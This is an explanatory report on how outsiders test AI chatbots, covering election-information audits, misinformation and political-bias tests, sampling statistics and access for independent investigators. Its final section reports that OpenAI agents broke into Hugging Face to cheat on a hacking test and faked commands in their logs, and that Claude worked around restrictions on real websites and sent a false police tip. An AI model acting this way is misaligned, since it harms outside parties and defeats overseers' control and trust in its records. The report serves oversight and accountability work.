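The remaining abuse was also concentrated. Of the 839 users behind the confirmed cases, the nine most active accounted for a fifth of the cases, and 170 repeat users accounted for more than half. X could have stopped much of the abuse by suspending a small number of accounts.

Grok's private services are much harder to assess. Conger and colleagues noted that X's January restrictions did not cover the separate Grok app and website. After X announced the restrictions, nine reporters tested the chatbot for Reuters' *Elon Musk’s Grok still produces sexualised images at times* and found that it still made sexualised pictures of people, even after they warned it that the subjects had not consented. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *X continues to host CSAM content* that the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found in September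 that Grok had enabled users to generate child sexual abuse material.

These findings show that the safeguards could fail, but not how often. Nobody outside the company can sample the app's output, because other people can see a picture only if the user shares a link to it. When Canada's commissioner asked for a breakdown of harmful images, X said it had removed 126 posts after reports from Canadian users. xAI said it had no reliable way to produce such a breakdown for the app and website.

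## Testing chatbots on elections and news

Voting questions suit outside testers because many have one right answer. Nobody outside a company can see what its chatbot told real voters, but anyone can ask the chatbot when registration closes in Michigan and check the reply against the state's website. Results go out of date quickly because states change their rules, candidates withdraw and companies update their products. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) calls for continuous monitoring so that policymakers and the public can understand how AI affects politics and have a say in it.

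### Asking the same questions again

From July to November 2024, researchers at MIT put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost every day for *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025). That produced about 16 million answers, according to Fortune (2025), and one of the researchers, Chara Podimata, wants a similar study of every election. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) mention several audits in *Inside AI's election news diet*, including MIT's LLM Election Observatory for the 2026 midterms.

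Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, runs a smaller version that relies on human judgement. It asks leading chatbots the same questions every day and scores the answers on factual accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance on contested questions. Its first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, came after ten weeks of testing. Fact checkers scored the answers to 22 questions, on subjects from simple facts to voter ID and asylum support.

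The results were better than the title suggests. Chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the main falsehoods about the more sensitive civic subjects. But they sometimes presented old information as current, or described a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. Full Fact found clear inconsistency in only a handful of cases, including one in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer. However, a tester who asks a question only once cannot tell whether it is one of those cases, and could publish a wrong answer that disappears the next day or miss one that returns later.

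Repeated tests also detect changes that would confuse a before-and-after comparison. The States United Democracy Center, an American non-profit, collected 497 answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI search in September and October 2025, then ran a second round that winter. Its *AI and Elections* reports that Google's AI began replacing written summaries with lists of links around 2 February 2026, especially for questions about elections. A list of links can't give a wrong deadline, but it doesn't answer the question either. When the researchers asked Google's AI the reason for the change, its response mentioned both accuracy and making search more profitable. That is poor evidence, because a chatbot is not a reliable source on its maker's business decisions. Over both rounds, the two products pointed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time (States United, 2026).

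### The voting test before the 2026 midterms

Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), an American non-profit, commissioned a test of seven products before the November 2026 midterms: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. Its contractor, Dewey Digital, used Google's autocomplete suggestions word for word as its questions. This protects IFPG from the charge of writing trick questions, although people may phrase their questions differently for a chatbot. By late October Dewey Digital had collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races.

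*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reported that 13.9% of answers about voting logistics in an October sample were outdated or got a stated fact wrong. In 5.9% of answers, the mistake could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline or turning up on the wrong day. Errors or outdated facts appeared in about a third of Claude's answers, a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's, so the average is a poor guide to any particular voter's risk. The products refused to answer, failed or gave no answer for 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

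A month earlier, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, had tested six models. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) found that 12% of answers to its general questions in English could mislead voters, twice IFPG's 5.9%. Most of the gap arises because ISD counted every outdated or inaccurate answer as potentially misleading, while IFPG counted only those likely to cause a practical mistake. The rates of outdated or inaccurate answers were close, at 12% for ISD and 13.9% for IFPG, even though the two groups asked different questions and tested different sets of products.

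Anthropic objected that IFPG had done part of its research through the API, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. IFPG replied that it had compared Claude's API and web answers internally and found them similar, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which draws on NPR's reporting.

Companies have objected for years that watchdogs' tests don't reflect their public products. In 2024 the newsroom Proof News tested five models through their APIs and judged 51% of the answers inaccurate. VOA reported that Meta responded that its public product would have done better. OpenAI and Google raised the same point about a trial by Full Fact (2026) that August, in which chatbots repeated false claims before and after Full Fact published corrections.

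Anthropic's objection that API tests miss an app's safeguards can be right. Shortly after the 2024 test, the company announced a trial of a pop-up that would send Claude users with election questions to TurboVote, a non-partisan voting site, according to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*. An API test would not show that pop-up. But Anthropic did not say that the missing safeguards would have corrected the deadlines Claude got wrong. Wang and colleagues compared apps with APIs on benchmark questions and found the APIs slightly more accurate on average, so there is no general reason to expect an app to remove an error rate of one in three. IFPG could strengthen its reply by publishing the comparison. Anthropic could put IFPG's questions to its own app and publish the answers to support its objection.

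Microsoft said it had "made improvements to how Copilot responds to election-related questions" but gave no details. Asking Copilot the October questions again would show whether it still makes the same errors, but not whether IFPG's test led to any improvement. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated systems, says in *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections* that its research substantially improved Copilot's safeguards against election misinformation in German. This is the group's own account, but it had tested chatbots repeatedly since 2023 and so had earlier results to compare.

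NPR also ran a test in which reporters posed as a liberal, an independent and a conservative voter in New York. All five chatbots at first declined to recommend candidates. When the reporters said they were in a hurry, every chatbot except Gemini gave the liberal and the conservative lists of candidates. A test that stopped after one question would have recorded five refusals. OpenAI called the experiment an attempt to elicit a particular response, and Anthropic said such requests made up about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude in one week of September. Both points bear on how often this happens, but a user's hurry is very mild pressure if a company has a rule against recommending candidates.

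### NewsGuard's tests of false claims

NewsGuard, the ratings company that the FTC investigated, tests whether chatbots repeat false claims in the news. In August 2025 it chose ten claims and put each to every chatbot in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a prompt that a malicious user might write to get around the safeguards (TechBriefly, 2025). Unlike Full Fact, NewsGuard uses current claims for each round, so companies can't prepare for a known list. But a worse score may just mean that the new claims were harder.

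Between August 2024 and August 2025, the share of chatbot answers that repeated a false claim rose from 18% to 35%, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*. The share of refusals fell from 31% to zero as chatbots began searching the web for current events. That leaves correct replies, which also rose, from 51% to 65%. Whether the chatbots got better or worse depends on how bad a refusal is compared with a falsehood. For a question about polling day, a refusal seems much less harmful than a falsehood, because a voter can easily look elsewhere.

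NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reported that just over 28% of answers from 11 chatbots were false in January 2026. In August 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested chatbots on foreign propaganda and found that they mostly handled it well. That test was narrower than NewsGuard's regular ones, so it can't show that the overall rate has fallen.

### How precise a percentage can be

Gardner's release doesn't say how many October answers the graders checked. Suppose there were 1,000, all independent of one another, and 139 were wrong. The same 95% margin formula as for the sample of Grok's images gives:

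1.96 × √(0.139 × 0.861 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 2.1 percentage points

The interval runs from 11.8% to 16.0%, which is precise enough for most purposes.

But a test of chatbots seldom consists of 1,000 unrelated answers. Testers usually repeat a smaller set of questions, and a chatbot that has picked up an old deadline will probably give it again tomorrow. Statisticians write the similarity between answers to the same question as ρ (rho). It is 0 if they are no more alike than answers to different questions, and 1 if they are always all right or all wrong. When each question gets *m* answers, the variance of the result grows by a factor of

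1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

and the margin grows by the square root of that factor. If the 1,000 answers came from 100 questions asked ten times each, the margin would depend on ρ as follows:

| ρ | Factor | Independent answers worth as much | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | ±2.1 points |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 357 | ±3.6 points |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 182 | ±5.0 points |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | ±6.8 points |

In practice ρ, the correlation between answers to the same question, can be high. When the Center for Countering Digital Hate sent ChatGPT's API 60 questions 20 times each, some questions never produced a harmful answer and the rest usually did. That pattern implies a ρ of at least 0.75, which cuts the effective sample size by a factor of about 15, from 1,200 answers to about 80 independent ones. The margin of error around the group's figure of 53% harmful answers then grows from 2.8 percentage points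 to about 11.

The wider margin of error applies when generalising from the 60 questions tested to similar ones. For conclusions about those 60 questions alone, each repeated answer can count as a separate observation.

Full Fact's design shows the same trade-off. Asking 22 questions every day for ten weeks can produce 1,540 answers from each chatbot. If ρ is 0.5, those answers measure general accuracy about as precisely as 43 independent answers would. Another year of the same questions would not raise that number above 44, but adding new questions could. Daily repetition is still the right way to find out whether an answer changes, which is what Full Fact wanted to know.

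NewsGuard tests each chatbot on three versions of each of ten claims, which gives 30 answers. It published only combined results until August 2025, when it began naming the products because, it said, a year of audits had made its data on each company robust enough (NewsGuard, 2025). The rates The Decoder reported nonetheless match a single round of 30 answers, including three wrong answers for Claude (10%), five for Gemini (16.67%) and twelve for ChatGPT (40%). Claude therefore led Gemini by only two answers. ChatGPT's rate has a margin of error of about 18 points if all 30 answers are independent, and 25 points if answers about the same claim have a correlation of 0.5.

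Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, largely avoided this problem in February 2026 by writing 150 new questions a day from that day's BBC reports. Over two weeks it put 2,100 questions to each of six chatbots, which gave each score a margin of error of about one percentage point. The best model got 95.6% right and the next 95.0%, a gap that chance could easily produce. The questions were multiple choice, so grading required no judgment, but few people use chatbots that way. Accuracy dropped sharply when a question contained a slightly wrong premise, as real questions often do.

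### When a test finds no failures

The margin formula doesn't work when a chatbot passes every test, because it gives a margin of zero. Testers can instead calculate the highest true failure rate at which the chatbot would still have at least a 5% chance of passing every test. If a chatbot fails at a rate *p*, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3 ÷ *n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

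If all 30 answers in a NewsGuard round are clean, the failure rate could still be about one in ten. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes 300 clean answers, and ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 takes 30,000. Repeats of the same question also count for less than new questions. Full Fact found that no chatbot repeated the main falsehoods on its sensitive subjects, but even if all 22 of its questions had been on those subjects, up to 14% of similar questions could still produce such a falsehood.

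Rare mistakes matter because so many people use chatbots. If a million people asked a chatbot when to vote and it gave the wrong day 1% of the time, 10,000 of them would be misinformed. In ISD's test, Meta's Muse Spark model twice gave Election Day as 4 November 2026, a day late, and a smaller test could easily have missed that error. A small test can prove that a chatbot makes a dangerous mistake, but finding no mistakes is only weak evidence that the chatbot is reliable. A company that advertises a clean score on 30 questions is therefore claiming more than the score supports.

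### Who pays for the tests

NewsGuard is a business that licenses its ratings and its catalogue of false claims to technology companies. Microsoft, whose Copilot NewsGuard tests, has been a customer. NewsGuard has a reason to be gentle with clients, but also a reason to publish alarming results, which advertise its product. Full Fact has taken substantial funding in past years from Google and Meta, which both make chatbots. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* links to the charity's general funding page but doesn't name who pays for the benchmark.

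Gardner's release names no donors to IFPG. Dewey Digital belongs to the Dewey Square Group, a consultancy founded by Democratic strategists, and the study included attack lines against Democratic candidates in ten races. The release mentions no matching questions about Republicans. These facts hardly affect the finding on voting logistics, because a registration deadline is the same for both parties. They would matter a great deal if IFPG used the study to argue that chatbots treat one party's candidates unfairly.

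Publicly funded testers can have a conflict of interest too. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, had journalists from 22 public broadcasters judge more than 3,000 chatbot answers about the news, and almost half the answers had at least one significant problem. The broadcasters had an interest in this result because they compete with chatbots for audiences and want credit when chatbots use their reporting. But they are also well placed to tell whether a chatbot has misquoted them.

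### What a test has to publish

A reader who distrusts a group's funding can still trust its test if others can repeat it, which requires the exact prompts, including any follow-up questions. Full Fact prints its questions and model answers in an appendix. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* says that the company provides prompts to researchers on request, which lets NewsGuard decide who checks its work. NewsGuard has reason to be cautious, since a chatbot's developer could fix the answers to published questions and nothing else. A tester could publish most of its questions at once and hold back the rest until after the next round. If a chatbot improved only on the published questions, that would suggest its developer had fixed those answers without fixing the wider problem.

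Testers also have to state when they ran the test and which product they used. "ChatGPT" is not specific enough, because the free app, the paid app and the API can differ, and the model can change from one month to the next. Settings also matter, especially whether the chatbot could search the web, because without search its answers won't reflect a deadline that changed last month. Location, language and memory of earlier conversations can also change an answer. The report by the EBU and BBC is a good example to follow, because its appendices cover the questions, the chatbots, how the testers generated the answers and how journalists reviewed them.

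Grading rules can change a headline failure rate more than sampling error does. Forum AI, a company that evaluates chatbots, asked four of them more than 3,100 questions and reported that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Nearly 36% of the same answers contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Readers need to know what counted as a failure, including whether refusals did.

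Finally, a test should report how often two graders, working separately, reached the same verdict. Raw agreement can look impressive when errors are rare. If each grader marks 14% of answers wrong at random, they will still agree 76% of the time, mostly on answers that both pass. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Graders who agree on 90% of such answers have a kappa of (0.90 − 0.76) ÷ (1 − 0.76), or about 0.58, which indicates only moderate agreement. Proof News wrote in *How We Tested Leading AI Models Performance on Election Queries* in 2024 that it hoped its work would lead to a transparent process for testing models on elections. Two years later, ISD and IFPG still defined a misleading answer differently. Until testers agree on definitions, they can publish the chatbots' answers so that anyone who disagrees with a grading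 rule can apply a different one.

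## Political bias in chatbots: activists, officials and rival tests

Tests of whether a chatbot favours the left or the right have no agreed set of correct answers, unlike tests of voting information. Conservatives have made most of the recent complaints about political bias in chatbots, and since January 2025 their party has also controlled the federal agencies that buy AI.

### Robby Starbuck and Meta

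Robby Starbuck is a conservative activist who campaigns against companies' diversity programmes. In August 2024 an X user posted false statements that Meta's chatbot had made about him, including that he was at the US Capitol riot on 6 January 2021. Starbuck then questioned the chatbot himself and found more false statements. According to Fox Business' *Robby Starbuck, Meta settle lawsuit over AI chatbot defamation claim*, the chatbot allegedly called him a white nationalist and recommended that he lose custody of his children. Fortune (2025) reported that he tried to resolve the matter with Meta, then sued for defamation in April 2025.

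The two sides settled that August. Starbuck became a consultant to Meta's Product Policy team to help reduce political bias and "hallucinations", false statements that chatbots invent. Eulerpool's *Meta agrees with Robby Starbuck on collaboration for politically neutral AI* (2025) reports that Starbuck had sought more than $5 million and that neither side disclosed the financial terms. He avoided a question about payment but said he had talked to Meta's managers and engineers about how they train models.

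Little else about his role is public. Neither side said that he could see training data or internal test results, or that Meta had to follow his advice. In a joint statement, they said Meta had made "tremendous strides" since it began talking to him, but they gave no figures. Meta's Llama 4 model did poorly on a political bias test that November, but Meta had released it in April, before he took the job. Starbuck predicted that the settlement would set an example for the industry. Two months later he sued Google over similar false statements.

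Meta had a good case for hearing him. A false claim that someone took part in a riot can ruin a reputation, and only the company can fix the model that produced it. Meta also said in April 2025 that leading models "historically have leaned left" on debated topics, so consulting a critic from the right made sense.

But Starbuck's evidence concerned false statements about one man, while his new job covered political bias in general. Chatbots also invent crimes for people who have no public political profile. ChatGPT, for example, told a Norwegian man that he had murdered two of his own children. A defamation claim is a good reason to correct the statements and pay damages, but it does little to justify giving the claimant a say in how a chatbot discusses politics.

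The secrecy makes this worse, because the people Starbuck campaigns against cannot find out whether he advised Meta on answers about them. PinkNews' *Meta appoints notorious anti-LGBTQ+ conspiracy theorist Robby Starbuck as AI bias advisor* (2025) shows how some of them saw the appointment. The announcement named no adviser with opposing views. Facebook's civil rights auditors also worked inside the company, but they consulted many groups and published their recommendations.

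### Missouri's question about presidents

In July 2025 Missouri's Republican attorney general, Andrew Bailey, who had earlier demanded records from Media Matters, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. He complained mainly about chatbots' answers to one prompt, which asked them to rank the last five presidents from best to worst on antisemitism. ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini put Donald Trump last, according to his office's statement, *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*. The office also accused Microsoft's Copilot of giving a misleading answer, but didn't say that it ranked Trump last.

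Bailey called this a "straightforward historical question" and pointed to Trump's support for Israel, including his decision to move the US embassy to Jerusalem. The Forward's *After AI chatbots rank Trump low on antisemitism* reports that the chatbots had cited Trump's use of the word "shylock" and his association with the white nationalist Nick Fuentes. A ranking depends on how much weight a person gives to policy towards Israel relative to remarks about Jews, so there is no single correct one. The chatbots would have done better to set out the evidence and decline to rank anyone.

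Bailey relied on Missouri's law against deceptive business practices, arguing that the companies advertised their chatbots as neutral. States have used similar laws against OpenAI over teenagers' safety, but those cases concern specific features that testers can check. Bailey demanded all internal records on how the companies select, curate or censor inputs, which is a lot to demand based on one disputed ranking.

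The libertarian magazine Reason accused Bailey of harassing companies for failing to spread pro-Trump propaganda. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* pointed out a contradiction among Republicans. Congressman Jim Jordan had demanded records from 16 technology companies to find out whether the Biden administration had pressed them to censor their AI products, while Bailey was in effect complaining that companies had censored too little. Bailey left office that September, and neither he nor his successor appears to have announced any findings.

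### The federal order and its contract rules

The federal government has more leverage because it is a large customer. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", an order that requires the language models agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. According to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), the order also named "diversity, equity, and inclusion" among the agendas it was meant to exclude. The order invites suspicion because it demands neutrality but uses one side's ideas as its example of bias.

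The order also did not specify how to measure ideological bias, as the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall complained in *AI’s Political Architecture*. That December, in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), the White House budget office told agencies to collect documents from vendors, including a description of the model and its rules for acceptable use, and to let users report biased answers. Agencies may also ask for a vendor's own bias test results, and they can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. Hickok (2026) criticised the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

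The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, then revised its contract clause several times. A March 2026 draft called for "commercial efforts" by contractors to comply with the neutrality rules, but the June draft required them to "ensure" compliance. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, explain that both drafts let the government test a model without warning. The government would have had to reveal its test questions and methods only if it penalised the contractor for bias.

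Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir objected to parts of the June draft, and that the neutrality rules were among the main complaints. The GSA conceded much of this, and the version that took effect on 19 October asks for "reasonable efforts" to make a model prioritise accuracy and objectivity and drops the ban on embedding partisan judgments. But Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content" and "other factors determined by the Government", and can suspend a model at any time.

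The new wording is better because accuracy is easier to check than neutrality. The power to test remains a problem, because if officials can decide what counts as ideological after reading an answer, a company's safest course is to avoid any answer that might annoy them. The clause could still change, since the GSA plans a formal rulemaking with public comment, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

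### Pressure from Democrats and progressive groups

Democrats have pressed AI companies too. In August 2024 five state election chiefs, four of them Democrats, wrote to Elon Musk after Grok wrongly told users that ballot deadlines had passed in several states, which implied that Kamala Harris could not get on the ballot there. Grok soon began directing users with election questions to a government voting site. The complaint was partly about harm to a Democratic candidate, but anyone could check the deadlines, and the fix did not favour any candidate.

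President Biden's budget office also used federal purchasing power. In March 2024 it told agencies to check AI systems that affect people's rights for discrimination, and to stop using them if they could not reduce the risk enough. The rule covered decisions such as who gets a benefit, not how chatbots discuss politicians. But conservatives are right that efforts to avoid discrimination can distort answers. A month earlier, Google's Gemini had drawn Nazi-era German soldiers as people of various races, after Google trained it, without orders from any official, to show a range of people.

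Progressive groups have also tried to use Trump's order. In August 2025 the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and its allies asked the budget office to keep Grok out of federal agencies, partly because they thought it violated the order's neutrality standard. The next month the GSA announced a deal to offer Grok to agencies. This doesn't prove favouritism, because the detailed contract rules did not exist yet, but Grok would be a good test of whether officials apply those rules evenly.

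None of these demands was for a chatbot to rate a politician more favourably, as Bailey's effectively was. The comparison is a little unfair to Republicans, because Democrats lost control of the executive branch just as chatbots became a major source of political information. A future Democratic administration would inherit the GSA's power to test for whatever it considers ideological.

### How researchers measure slant

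On 1 December 2026 Vice President JD Vance accused the creators of nearly every major AI model of building their own progressive and secular views into its answers, according to webindia123's *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views* (2026). Molloy (2026), in *The Right's "Liberal Bias" Con Is Alive and Well*, replied that Vance had overlooked Musk, the one developer caught doing this. Both claims are partly about developers' intentions, which outsiders can't test, though they can test whether a model's answers lean politically.

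The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall left that judgement to the public. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. More than 10,000 Americans then made about 180,000 assessments, comparing pairs of answers without knowing which model had written them. Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that on 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw it in the models of seven.

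The agreement between the parties makes this the best evidence for Vance's claim that the answers lean left, but it supports his explanation much less. Models from Musk's xAI had the second-strongest perceived slant to the left, after OpenAI's, so an owner's politics are a poor guide to how the answers read. Another explanation is training data, to which Meta attributed the slant in leading models.

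The companies test their own models differently. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts, five for each of 100 topics, ranging from angrily liberal to angrily conservative. OpenAI had GPT-5 grade the answers for faults such as presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side or amplifying the user's anger. GPT-5's own answers scored about 30% lower for bias than those of older models. Angry liberal prompts produced more biased answers than angry conservative ones.

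OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. The figure is low partly because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one response in a hundred were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones. OpenAI's researchers told Axios that the public probably perceives more bias than they had found (Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025)). They may be right, but the percentage of political responses that show bias would better address the public's suspicion.

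Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of prompts that asked for the same kind of help from opposing sides, such as an essay for and against a policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether each model had helped both sides equally well. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic ran Claude with its standard instructions, which the company had just updated to ask for even-handedness, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without any. Anthropic acknowledged that such differences could affect the results.

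Both companies published their results while the administration was campaigning against "woke AI", as Fortune (2025) pointed out about Anthropic. A month after Anthropic's test, the budget office issued a memo that gives prompt pairs on political topics as an example of a test vendors might run. A company could therefore design a test, grade it with its own model and submit the score to win a federal contract.

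Of the tests run outside the companies, those by David Rozado, a New Zealand academic, come closest to a conservative group's audit. According to the Hoover Institution, he found that many popular models consistently give left-of-centre answers and cite left-leaning figures more often than right-wing ones. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, published a similar analysis by him in 2025. Groups on each side tend to test for the failures they already worry about. Left-leaning groups have mostly tested chatbots for discrimination, falsehoods and danger to users, and none appears to have published a comparable measure of partisan slant.

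### Why the results disagree

A tester's choice of topics can decide the result. *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent, and persuasive* compares 31 models with American legislators, judges and voters, and argues that their small average slant comes from extreme views on different topics that cancel out. Suppose a model scores −0.8 (strongly left) on six topics and +0.8 (strongly right) on four. Its average is

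(6 × −0.8 + 4 × 0.8) ÷ 10 = −0.16

which looks like a mild lean to the left. A conservative group that tested only the six topics would report −0.8, and a progressive group that tested only the other four would report +0.8. Neither would have made up a single answer.

Tests also disagree because they define neutrality differently. Grok did well on Anthropic's test and badly with Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's raters, though the two tests used different versions of Grok. A model can write equally good essays for both sides and still lean left when someone asks it whether to abolish the death penalty. Raters can also mistake a fact for slant if their party disputes it, and Hall warns that an answer people see as neutral may be factually wrong.

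The model's guess about who is asking matters as well. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models survey questions that Democrats and Republicans had already answered. On the 500 most partisan questions, they changed only how the asker introduced themselves:

| How the asker introduced themselves | Questions on which the model's answers were closer to Democrats' |
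|---|---|
| No introduction | 70–77% |
| "As a progressive Democrat" | 85–93% |
| "As a conservative Republican" | 14–43% |

When asked what answer an unidentified asker wanted, the models chose the Democrats' preferred option 75% of the time. Most models also guessed that the asker was a researcher or pollster. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that standard tests partly measure how a model tailors its answers to suit its presumed tester. The models might instead have read "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as a request for a conservative answer, which would make the shift in their answers less surprising.

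A conservative user may get very different answers from those in a published test. Naming the conservative Heritage Foundation or the liberal Center for American Progress as the asker also changed the answers, though by less, so a watchdog that mentions its own name in a prompt could influence the result it then reports.

### Remedies for a partisan watchdog

A watchdog can limit the effect of its politics by using a panel of judges from both parties. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's raters show that such a panel can agree on which way an answer leans, even when its members disagree about how far. Some evidence suggests that balanced panels also judge facts well. In a 2021 experiment by Jennifer Allen and colleagues, small, politically balanced groups of ordinary readers rated the accuracy of news stories. Their average ratings matched those of professional fact-checkers about as closely as the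 fact-checkers' ratings matched one another. The main drawback is cost, since Hall says surveys as large as his are too expensive to run regularly.

Opposing groups could also each write half the questions before anyone sees an answer. No chatbot test appears to have done this, so there is no direct evidence that it works. OpenAI and Anthropic included both sides' views, but their own staff controlled the final list of questions. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall came a little closer by adding some questions that members of the public suggested. If the opposing groups reported the scores for each half separately, readers could see how much the result depended on who wrote the questions.

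Disclosing funders is the easiest remedy and probably the weakest. In a 2005 experiment, Daylian Cain and colleagues asked people to guess the value of jars of coins with help from advisers who earned more when the guesses were high. When the advisers disclosed this incentive, they exaggerated more, and the guessers did not discount the advice enough. Watchdogs should still name their funders, though doing so doesn't make a biased test fair.

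Tests with published prompts have the best record in this field. Törnberg and Schimmel could rerun well-known political tests with one change because the questions were public, and they found a weakness that earlier testers had missed. Anthropic released its prompts and grading instructions, along with a check that used GPT-5 as a second grader. *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* shows that the two graders disagreed most about Llama 4, because GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded neutral but did not do what the user had asked. Llama 4's low score therefore depends partly on a grading choice that readers can examine. The GSA could let companies and the public examine its tests in the same way by publishing its questions, the models' answers and its grading rules after each round.

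## How much access outside testers need, and how much they get

A watchdog can learn how a chatbot answers questions by sending it some, but AI models also act where no outsider can watch. In July 2026 about 700 of OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models and datasets, and broke into its systems to look for ways to cheat on a hacking test. OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Nobody could have found the breach by prompting ChatGPT, because the agents were running inside OpenAI and most were copies of a research model the company did not intend to release.

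### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI let three outsiders investigate. Two worked for METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, and the third was the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They took no payment. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but the company invited them back twice, and they spent six days there in total (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

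OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including how the agents reasoned and whether they hid their actions. Six resembled questions the investigators had already proposed, and OpenAI added the seventh, about whether the hacking test had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how training had produced the behaviour and whether similar incidents had happened before. OpenAI also chose the dates, so the investigation covered events only up to 13 July, although the agents went on compromising OpenAI's own systems after that.

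The investigators received 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had used to coordinate, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' raw reasoning. They could not query the research model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had cut off its own researchers' access to the model too. Like Facebook's civil rights auditors, the three investigators had to ask the company for data and could not search its systems themselves.

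The extra days made a large difference, because if they had left after two days, they would have had to trust OpenAI's selection of transcripts. On the first two visits they had only about 285, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. On the third they got 1,196 from a broader search. They then chose 100 messages at random and looked for the transcripts that had produced them. This check persuaded them that their set covered well over 95% of the board's activity.

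Wijk and colleagues also needed OpenAI's help to read so much material. They used about $400,000 of free credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, analyse the transcripts. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack, and the researchers say they cannot rule out that it misled them. Using another company's model might have avoided this problem, but OpenAI would have had to send confidential transcripts to a competitor.

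OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public. It allowed only thirty direct quotations of the models' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in the private version of the report, and removed some details of how it had trained the research model. The investigators could describe the terms of their work and state whether the redactions mattered. They wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise. Readers can't check that statement, but they know who made it and under what rules. Two months earlier, METR (2026) had evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under stricter terms, which required OpenAI's communications and legal staff to approve its whole post.

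Despite the limits, the report includes findings that no outside test could have produced. At least 96 transcripts contained commands that the agents had faked in the record, usually as small experiments. Access to a company's logs may therefore not settle every dispute, since a capable agent may be able to tamper with them.

It was also the only independent investigation. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the security company CrowdStrike validated key findings, but CrowdStrike did so as OpenAI's adviser.

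### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, during the company's evaluations and internal use. In most cases, Claude met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic took two months to detect and report it.

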